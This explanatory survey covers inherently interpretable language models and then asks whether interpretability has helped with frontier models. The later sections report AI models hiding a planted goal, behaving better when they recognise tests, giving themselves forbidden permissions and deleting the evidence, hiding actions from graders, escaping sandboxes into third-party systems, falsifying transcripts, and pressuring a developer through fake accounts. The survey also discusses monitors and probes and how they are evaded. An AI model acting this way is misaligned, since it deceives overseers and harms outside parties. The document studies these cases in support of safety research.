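Probes, autoencoders, attribution graphs and edits all start with a finished model that nobody designed to be readable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this is the wrong approach, at least when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model on every input, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, the person relying on it does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

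### Rudin's argument

Rudin proposes training a readable model from the start instead. For many problems, she rejects the common view that readable models are less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a secret formula that some American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It may use more than a hundred pieces of information, but Rudin and her colleagues found a list of three rules that was about as accurate on data from Florida. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

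She expects such models to exist because of what statisticians call the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. It contains every model, from some large family F, that performs almost as well as the best one:

R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ}

L is a model's loss, f\* is the best model, and θ is the small drop in performance that someone would accept. When outcomes are hard to predict, as arrests are, many different models do about equally well, so the set is large. Rudin reasons that a large set probably contains at least one model that people can read, though it could still contain only unreadable ones.

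Rudin's evidence came mostly from tables of data whose columns, such as age and prior offences, already had meanings, and she limited her claim about accuracy to data with meaningful features. The readable pneumonia model also used such data. A language model's raw inputs are tokens, and knowing that the fortieth token is "bank" barely helps to predict what comes next. Someone or something must first compute useful features from the tokens, and neural networks took over that work.

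Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, draws a different lesson from the Rashomon set. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out that two networks can predict equally well but work differently inside, so an explanation found after training describes whichever network training happened to produce. They propose choosing the readable parts before training, so that every training run has to use them.

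### Word senses and concept bottlenecks

*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) fixes the parts at the level of words. Each word in the vocabulary has 16 vectors, called senses, which are the same wherever the word occurs. A transformer reads the text and computes only how much weight each sense should get. The model then adds up the weighted senses:

o = Σⱼ Σₗ αⱼₗ sₗ(xⱼ)

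Here sₗ(xⱼ) is sense l of the word at position j, αⱼₗ is its weight, and the model scores possible next words directly from the total, o. Because this last step is linear, each sense always favours the same next words, which researchers can list. Hewitt and colleagues found that one sense of job titles such as "nurse" carried much of the gender stereotype, and reduced the bias by shrinking that sense. They also edited the senses of "MacBook" so that the model linked it with HP instead of Apple.

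The Backpack model needed 170 million parameters to match the loss of a 124-million-parameter transformer, which is a modest increase. But the weights α on each word's senses come from a transformer that is as hard to read as any other. Someone can see which sense of "nurse" favoured "she" and still not know why the model gave that sense so much weight in a particular sentence.

A concept bottleneck model makes its predictions from concepts rather than words. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for tasks such as grading arthritis from X-rays. One part of the network predicts features that doctors recognise, such as bone spurs, and a second part uses only those features to predict the grade.

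*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to text. To build a classifier, the researchers had ChatGPT suggest concepts for each class, automatically scored the training texts for each concept, and trained one neuron per concept to predict its score. A sparse linear layer then chose the class. Their classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

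Generating text was harder, because no short list of concepts contains everything a model needs to write a sentence. So Sun and colleagues added unlabelled neurons next to the concept neurons in a model based on Llama 3 8B. They used adversarial training to keep the labelled concepts out of the unlabelled neurons, since otherwise the model could have ignored the concept neurons. Madsen and colleagues consider such concept lists, for example four categories of news, far too narrow for a general language model.

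### Steerling-8B

In February 2026, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with eight billion parameters and about 33,000 named concepts. People could not label its training data by hand, so the company built a system called Atlas to do it:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages and wrote about 500 million descriptive tags, 14 million of them distinct.
2. Atlas grouped similar tags, discarded poor groups and gave each remaining group a name and a description. These became the concepts.
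3. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages.

Names written by a language model can sound sensible without fitting the concept, so the company had people rate how well each name suited the words most typical of its concept. In this pilot, Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for plausible but wrong names from nearby concepts.

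Inside Steerling, the transformer produces a vector h as usual. A module between the transformer and the output then rewrites it as a sum:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each named concept has a learned vector Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The second sum covers about 100,000 concepts learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. Each token's score is the dot product of the whole sum with that token's weights. Suppose a concept for clinical trials has an activation of 0.8, and the dot product of its vector with the weights for "placebo" is 2.5. The concept adds exactly 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to the score of "placebo". The arithmetic is the same as in the film-review table, with the column of names restored.

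The labels apply to whole passages, so the model has to learn during training which tokens express a concept. A passage counts as containing a concept if at least one token expresses it. For example, if two tokens each have an activation of 0.5, the passage's score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Other parts of the training objective shrink the remainder and discourage the unlabelled concepts from duplicating the named ones.

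Unlike most LLMs, Steerling is also a diffusion model, which starts with a block of masked tokens and can fill them in any order. This gives it a learned representation of a missing word, which ordinary models lack. Researchers can use that representation as a baseline, estimating a prompt word's influence by comparing the word with a mask.

### What Steerling costs and what it explains

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also trained a series of smaller models with and without the concept module to isolate its effect. They conclude that the module reduces performance slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale.

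That conclusion is less certain than it sounds because models of every size used the same list of concepts. The module therefore took up about 89% of the parameters in a ten-million-parameter model but only about 4% in Steerling. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this handicapped the smallest concept models and made the improvement with size look steeper. But a curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72.

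Concepts accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to Steerling's predictions, and the remainder for 12%. But the 88% includes the unlabelled concepts, which people still have to interpret, as they do the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The percentage also doesn't reflect contributions cancelling out. If the named concepts add 6 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, concepts account for 92% of the total size, but the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2. Guide Labs offers better evidence by removing the remainder, which changed the results only slightly on several benchmarks.

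A pseudonymous forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable while the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The design rules out the simplest version of this problem because each score includes the concepts' contributions. But a concept can still contain more information than its name suggests, a problem known as leakage. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept named "sports" might also carry information about gender. Deleting it would have the calculated effect on the score, but the person deleting it would not realize they had also removed information about gender. To discourage leakage, the researchers sometimes replace the model's own concept activations with the correct labels during training.

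Editing is also less simple than the formula suggests. When the researchers suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its contribution, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been making them less likely. They now subtract only the positive contributions. Their steering method also adds the concept's direction to earlier layers of the transformer, where nobody can calculate the effect beforehand. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* shows steering produce text on different subjects from one generic prompt, but it uses a base model that has not learned to follow instructions. Prompting, which beat steering in AxBench, would be less effective on such a model.

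The release post also claims that Steerling can identify the training data that "drove the output". The technical report claims only that a search finds training passages similar to the output, and those passages may not have influenced it.

Steerling comes closer to passing the naming test than an ordinary LLM does, because its designers chose many of the names before training and can check them against labelled text. It detects its named concepts with an AUC of 96.2%. But the names describe only the last step, and the transformer that sets the activations is still opaque. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

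### Transformers made mostly of zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the computation itself readable. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every number in the residual stream. The OpenAI team removed nearly all of these connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

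They trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

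The circuit for closing a string has 12 parts and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the end of the text attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end.
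3. A positive value makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

This is a complete account of how the model does the task, down to individual weights. The key explains why attention goes where it does, which an attribution graph for an ordinary model leaves out. However, some neurons in these circuits have other uses elsewhere in the training text.

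A second circuit made it possible to predict the model's mistakes. It determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose, for illustration, that the model writes two brackets whenever the average is above 0.08.

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
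| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One bracket | Yes |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two brackets | Yes |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket | No |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | Two brackets | No |

The real model made both kinds of mistake. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, although the researchers had inferred the weakness from the sparse model. Few explanations of a language model have done as well on the prediction test.

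Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. More complex tasks still involved parts with several uses. Replacing the unused parts with their average activations is also a fairly lenient test, and the circuits did not fully pass a stricter one that swaps in activations from other texts.

### The price of sparsity, and bridges to ordinary models

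Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because modern AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste that capacity. On an Nvidia H100, the units designed for such blocks can do about 16 times as many calculations per second as the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not think sparse models of this kind can ever match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable.

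Bridges are a proposed way to use a sparse model to study an ordinary one. Researchers train the sparse model alongside an ordinary model that is already trained, and add small networks at every layer that translate activations between the two in both directions. The training rewards accurate text prediction when one model starts a computation and the other finishes it. Researchers can then find a readable part in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the ordinary model.

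In one test on a four-layer model, Gao and colleagues changed the part that records the type of quotation mark. The translated change made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show only that bridges can translate a few concepts. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges for narrow subjects such as deception or refusal, which would take less computation than copying everything a large model does.

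*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether people can explain single weights without first choosing a task. It reports that they often can in sparse models, including OpenAI's coding model, but not in the ordinary models used for comparison. Zero weights are trivially easy to explain because they do nothing, but the paper reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have explanations too. This would help with coverage, because someone could in principle go through every weight and count those left unexplained.

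### Language models as feature engineers

A small readable model can often make the decisions needed to sort reviews or predict hospital admissions. The hard part of building one was always feature engineering, and a language model can now do much of that work.

CAAFE (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023) does this for tables of data. It gives a language model a description of the dataset, and the model writes Python code for new columns, with a reason for each. For instance, it might compute body mass index from height and weight. CAAFE keeps a column only if it improves predictions on held-out data. Across 14 datasets, the average AUC rose from 0.798 to 0.822. *LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025) extends this into a longer search by giving the language model the scores of its earlier programs before it writes new ones.

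The new features have written definitions, as SpamAssassin's tests did, so anyone can check them. But the main CAAFE experiments used them as inputs to TabPFN, itself a transformer, so the final prediction was not readable. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data would also have passed a test of accuracy.

For text, Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023) proposed a method in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with Large Language Models during Training* that needs the language model only while the classifier is being built. Caruana, who led the later pneumonia study, was one of the researchers. Their linear version splits a text into short phrases, and the language model converts each phrase separately into a vector φ:

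score = Σ w·φ(phrase)

Training fits one list of weights, w. The product w·φ(phrase) is a fixed number for each phrase, so the finished classifier is a table of phrases and their scores. The language model's knowledge lets the classifier give a sensible score to "barely watchable" even if the phrase never appeared in the training reviews. In some tests this simple model did better than GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. But it scores each phrase separately, so it misses anything that depends on how distant parts of a text relate.

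### Ten questions about a film review

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) still uses a language model, which answers a list of yes-or-no questions about each text. A linear model then makes a prediction from the answers. The researchers used this method to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. It worked better than an established readable method and needed few questions. A 2025 follow-up by some of the same researchers reported that 35 questions were enough to beat existing methods on two kinds of brain recording.

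Here is how the same idea could work on the film review from the six-feature classifier example. The questions and weights are invented. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0.

| Question for the language model | Answer | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reviewer enjoy the film? | Yes | 2.4 | +2.4 |
| Does the reviewer expect others to like it? | Yes | 1.8 | +1.8 |
| Does the review praise the cast? | Yes | 1.0 | +1.0 |
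| Does it praise the music? | Yes | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Does it criticise the writing? | Yes | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Does it call the film hokey or predictable? | Yes | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Was the reviewer bored? | No | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Does the reviewer regret seeing it? | No | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Does it compare the film badly with another? | No | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Is the praise sarcastic? | No | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Bias | | | −0.5 |
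| **Score** | | | **+3.0** |

A score of 3.0 gives a probability of 0.95 that the review is positive. The reasons are also better than in the original table, where the review's length decided the result. If the designer decides that music should not count, they can set its weight to 0, which lowers the score by exactly 0.5 and leaves the label the same.

The table does not explain why the language model gave each answer. Suppose the model mistakes the reviewer's enthusiasm for sarcasm. It answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the last, so the score falls to −0.2 and the label becomes "negative". The table shows which two answers caused this, but the reason for them lies somewhere in the model's billions of parameters. The name-finding system of 2003 had the same limitation.

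It also limits the effect of the edit. The language model's answer that the reviewer enjoyed the film may be based partly on the remark that the music made them want to dance. Music then still affects the score through the first question, even though its own weight is 0.

Still, these features are much easier to check than a latent or a neuron, because anyone can read a review and see whether it criticises the writing. A designer can have people answer the same questions for a few hundred reviews and measure how often the language model gets each one wrong. Someone who disagrees with a decision can point to the wrong answer and have it corrected.

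Rudin's point applies again to the choice of questions, since different lists may predict equally well. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, by Feng and colleagues, has a language model propose questions and uses statistics to estimate how strongly the data support each set, instead of presenting one list as the only answer. The number of answers needed is also a problem, because asking ten questions about each of a million reviews requires ten million answers. Benara and colleagues showed that a smaller model can learn to give all the answers at once, but this adds another opaque step.

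For classification, this approach restores most of what the old systems offered and in some ways improves on them, because designers can now use features such as sarcasm that nobody knew how to program. It helps much less when the output is text. A list of yes-or-no answers doesn't contain enough information for a linear model to write a customer reply or a working program, so those tasks still require a model whose computation is mostly unreadable.

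## Has interpretability helped with real problems in frontier models?

Some commercial language models have already done things their developers did not want. An interpretability tool helps with such a problem if it finds or fixes something that a simpler method would not. The simpler methods are fairly good, and they include questioning the model, reading its written reasoning, searching its training data, and having another language model review its transcripts.

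### Auditing a model with a planted goal

Tools for finding hidden goals are hard to test on an ordinary model, because nobody knows for certain what goals it has. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by deliberately training a hidden goal into a model. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The researchers trained their model on invented documents claiming that reward models give higher scores to answers with certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to include some of these features in its answers. The model also began to include features it had encountered only in the documents, so it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. Further training taught it not to admit to this goal.

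Four teams who knew nothing about the training then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only exchange text with the model, didn't find it.

The winning teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also tested the model's behaviour and searched its training data. A team that found the training documents about reward models and chocolate may not have needed an autoencoder. All three winning teams had both the weights and the data, so the game doesn't show which mattered more, and there was only one losing team for comparison. The game does show that an auditor with only chat access can miss a goal that other auditors find within days.

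In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder version of this audit to test their natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. The auditor was an AI agent with no access to the training data. It found the hidden goal in about 12% of attempts with the autoencoders, compared with under 3% with other interpretability tools.

That is at least a fourfold improvement, although the agent still failed seven times out of eight. If attempts were independent, ten attempts with a 12% success rate would find the goal at least once 72% of the time, compared with 26% for ten attempts with a 3% success rate. But most of the ten reports would be wrong or empty, and the auditor would need some other way to identify a correct one. The organisers of an auditing game can do this because they planted the goal.

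Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, have done less well as tools for auditors. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2026 that giving oracles to auditing agents brought no clear gain, although they had found earlier that oracles could sometimes extract a secret word. These findings are compatible because, to benefit from an oracle, an agent has to think of the right question, decide whether to believe the answer, and learn something it could not have learned by talking to the model. Even an oracle that reads activations better than other tools can add little if the agent already has a dozen other ways to investigate.

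### When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests

Interpretability's best-known success with a commercial model concerns the reliability of safety tests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in situations designed to tempt a model into harmful or dishonest behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action.

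Anthropic's interpretability researchers used steering to weaken Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested. They measured the difference in activations between a prompt telling the model that it was in a test and one telling it that it was talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. With this steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

Simpler methods would have had trouble here. A prompt would have had to mention tests, and Nanda and colleagues doubt that test designers can keep making scenarios realistic enough to fool models as they improve. Steering doesn't require a perfectly realistic scenario. It also needed very little interpretability. The researchers only partly understood what was happening inside the model, and directions from sparse autoencoders did not work better than the direction from the single pair of prompts.

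The 8% figure does not measure how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic's scenarios were unusually tempting, so the ordinary rate could be far lower. The steering also only partly reduced the model's awareness of being tested, so stronger or better-targeted steering might have produced a higher figure.

Steering can also cause misbehaviour by damaging the model. If pushing equally hard in unrelated directions made the model misbehave in 3% of cases, only about five of the eight points would be evidence about test awareness. The direction for "this is a test" might also overlap with one for "this situation is morally suspicious". Subtracting it would then make the model less cautious as well as less aware of the test. Nanda and colleagues call such side effects a core difficulty for the method.

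Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compared test cases with similar ones from real use. Models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in the tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model infers the test is measuring. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were good enough for ranking models.

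Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use requires no access to activations, which makes it a serious alternative to steering for common behaviours. It works less well for rare and dangerous behaviours, because a company wants to know about those before release, and a few million ordinary conversations may contain no comparable case.

### Signs of concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

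When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card that reports how they tested it. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, includes a broad assessment of whether the model behaves as intended, based partly on interpretability.

*Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes a case in which the model inserted code into a file to give itself permission for an edit it should not have been able to make. The model then removed the evidence and described the removal as innocent tidying. Researchers found that internal representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time. An activation verbaliser described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

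These readings are relevant to why the model acted as it did, and a developer should respond differently to a cover-up than to a clumsy attempt at housekeeping. But the readings are not independent, because both tools use the same model's activations. They also may add little to the transcript, since a careful reader who sees a program grant itself a forbidden permission and then delete the evidence will probably suspect a cover-up from the transcript alone. Showing that the tools helped would require comparing the conclusions drawn from them with those of a language model given only the transcript, over many cases where the truth is known.

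A second case is better evidence because the model's written reasoning showed less of the problem. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview once reasoned internally during training about how to hide its actions from the program that graded it. It wrote none of this in its scratchpad, so monitoring the scratchpad alone would have missed it. Anthropic says that nearly all of the severe incidents came from earlier internal versions of the model, and that the final version is greatly improved, though not free of reckless and deceptive behaviour.

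Studying model internals has also produced at least one result that few people would have guessed. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the card, says that the researchers derived directions for emotions from the model's activations on stories about characters who felt them. Steering towards pleasant emotions increased destructive actions, and steering towards unpleasant ones reduced them. Researchers can test whether this happens in other models, a hypothesis they would have had little reason to propose from reading transcripts.

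### Investigating real break-ins

In 2026 several models attacked real computer systems during security tests, which gave interpretability researchers problems to study that nobody had planted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

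Anthropic found these cases by searching text. An AI agent first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts, which led Anthropic to three incidents. The agent missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and staff found a fourth incident while assembling material for outside investigators. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Activations probably could not have replaced this search, because Anthropic first had to establish which machines the model had contacted.

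Activations might be more useful for judging whether the models knew what they were doing. In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model tried eight times to quit the exercise and couldn't. It then found a machine that belonged to someone else, used a password stored there to take control, and viewed one person's private information.

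SC Media reports that only 1% of the blocks of the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility that its target might belong to an unrelated third party. It also reports that when Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, 79% of its answers described the target as something built for the exercise. The other 21% described it as a real machine but still a permitted target in the challenge. None of the answers described the owner as probably an outsider.

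This evidence points to a careless mistake more than deliberate wrongdoing. But a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced it, and its later answers are new text that may not describe the original computation. An investigator with a good probe for "this system belongs to someone outside the exercise" could check the model's activations at the moment of the attack. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. He counts the work on these incidents among his team's recent efforts.

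In a larger attack in July 2026, agents in a security test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had used. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear. He says the same of OpenAI's own report. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its researchers could not either.

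Henry thinks investigators needed to see inside the model, partly because the agents had tried to falsify the written record. The agents believed a scoring program would read their transcripts and looked for ways to edit them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better ones it had missed.

That is a good argument that investigators need another source of evidence, but as Henry acknowledges, it doesn't show that current tools would have supplied it. Investigators who can no longer run a model also can't study its activations unless someone recorded them at the time. And OpenAI says that a simple method, monitoring written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but its monitoring system was not running during the test.

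Better tools might have settled a disagreement that followed another incident. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and that newer models behaved better. The two disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they noticed they were being tested. A year after the work on Sonnet 4.5, researchers could weaken a model's awareness of tests but still had no agreed way to tell which explanation was right.

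### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Some of the evidence against sparse autoencoders comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who had spent most of 2024 improving them. In March 2025, they reported a test on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected a classifier built from readable latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe. If a latent really represents "asking how to hurt someone", it should still work when the wording changes, while a probe might have learned an incidental pattern in the training examples.

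The researchers trained several classifiers on the same labelled prompts and then tested them on prompts of a kind missing from training.

| Classifier | On familiar prompts | On unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the full activation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One latent | Could not fit the examples well | Poor |
| About 20 latents | Good | Clearly worse than the probe |

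A specialised autoencoder trained on conversations closed about half of the gap, but the plain probe still did better. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent. At least for this task and this autoencoder, the part of the activation that no latent captures contained some useful information. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier thought this part might be mostly noise.

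Sparse autoencoders have done better in other experiments. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that classifiers using autoencoder latents outperformed those using raw activations when they took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. This agreed with a 2024 result by Bricken and colleagues. Using the highest value makes sense when a single phrase reveals the nature of a request. If a latent reaches 8 on one token of a 200-token message and is zero on the rest, its maximum is 8 but its average is only 0.04.

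The same study found that a simple change, which needs no autoencoder, made raw probes considerably better: adding a description of the monitoring task to the model's prompt before the probe reads the activations. The gain was larger when there were few training examples or when the test texts differed from them. Autoencoder latents and raw probes therefore perform more similarly than DeepMind's result alone suggests, but the comparison depends on how each method combines its readings and how much effort has gone into improving the raw probes. AxBench had already found latents weak at both detecting and steering chosen concepts.

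Linear probes have become part of real products. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research digest, describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that use probes to catch misuse. The probe checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive language model. The savings can be large. If a probe flagged 5% of conversations, for example, the language model would not have to read the other 95%.

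Anthropic's system reads both the user's request and the model's reply, uses activations from every layer, and tries to detect help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. It did well when testers tried to get around it. DeepMind's system reads only the request, uses one middle layer, and tries to detect help with cyberattacks, a harder problem according to the digest. For cyberattacks, known tricks still got past every method tried more than 1% of the time.

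These probes are probably the most useful result of work on model internals for developers so far, and among the simplest. They are used to detect dangerous users, though, and detecting a model that misbehaves on its own initiative is a different problem. Nobody has shown with these systems that a probe would keep working if training rewarded the model for not triggering it.

### DeepMind and Anthropic change direction

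DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing autoencoders after its results in March 2025, and that December it announced a wider change. The team had been working on mechanistic interpretability, which studies the mechanisms inside a network, with the eventual aim of reverse-engineering models completely. Nanda and colleagues now call for "pragmatic interpretability", which starts from a problem in AI safety and uses whatever method works.

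The team's main criticism of its earlier work is that it had measured the wrong thing. For months the researchers improved autoencoders on two measures, how accurately the dictionary rebuilt an activation and how few latents it used. A perfect reconstruction would obviously be valuable, but they could not say how a somewhat better one would be useful. Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement. He learned more once the team asked what autoencoders could do. They turned out to be quite good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but they performed worse than probes and steering vectors whenever the researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

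The team now chooses a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should track a larger aim. If the aim is to stop future models from acting differently in tests, one proxy task is to try to stop a current model from doing so. Researchers begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and invent new ones only if these fail. The team still welcomes open-ended exploration, but tries to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything a test can confirm.

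Nanda and colleagues admit that a proxy can mislead too. In their example, a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts like "I should lie now" would do extremely well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but fail against a model that deceives strategically. They leave room for the older aim of full understanding as one bet among several, but they think it is still far out of reach. Models increasingly rely on long chains of sampled text, tool use and repeated exchanges, so explaining the computation of a single token explains less of what they do. They also saw no sign that models designed for readability would become cheap enough to compete at the frontier.

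Nanda suggests using interpretability to explain specific suspicious actions, a more modest goal than proving a model safe. Suppose a model inserts a serious security hole into a program that monitors other models, and investigators want to know whether it was confused or did this on purpose. They would have one action to explain and a few hypotheses to test, which is far easier than showing that no deception exists anywhere in the model.

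Anthropic moved in a similar direction a year later. In a statement of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that its team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by decomposing them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted substantially towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

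The reasons differ somewhat from DeepMind's. Nanda stresses that the ambitious work had delivered little, while Lindsey emphasizes that the practical work has become urgent. One worry is that written reasoning may stop being a reliable guide to how a model reaches its answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the simple method of reading a model's written reasoning, which has often been good enough, will work less well, and methods that read activations will look better by comparison even if they do not improve.

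The two statements are significant because they come from the teams that had invested most in the older approach. But they are judgements about where to put effort, and both teams work for companies that need to make their next model safe enough to release. An academic group without that deadline might reasonably choose differently. Neither statement shows that full decomposition is impossible. Cammarata's claim that most neurons are already readable appeared only seven weeks before Anthropic's statement, and if he is right, the older project may take less work than either company assumed.

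### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 and on its sparse transformers, answered DeepMind within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares working without mechanistic understanding to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Programmers can find many faults this way, but some are much easier to find with a debugger, which lets them stop the program and inspect its state. Gao thinks understanding is most valuable when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they may when a model is scheming. He also expects understanding to carry over to future models better than tricks that happen to work on current ones.

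His own research gives this some support. The bracket-counting circuit in a sparse transformer predicted mistakes that ordinary models also made, and no one had to pick a proxy task in advance to learn that. He also points to steady progress towards simpler circuits that pass stricter tests. The weakness is that the models in which researchers have found such circuits are thousands of times smaller than the ones that broke into real systems.

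*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how pragmatic researchers measure success. Interpretability requires things that prompting does not, such as access to the weights and time to study them. If every project must beat prompting on a practical task, the projects that survive will be those that improve a metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better afterwards. The essay's example is natural language autoencoders, which don't let anyone trace which part of an activation led to a description and can invent the thoughts that a monitor is looking for.

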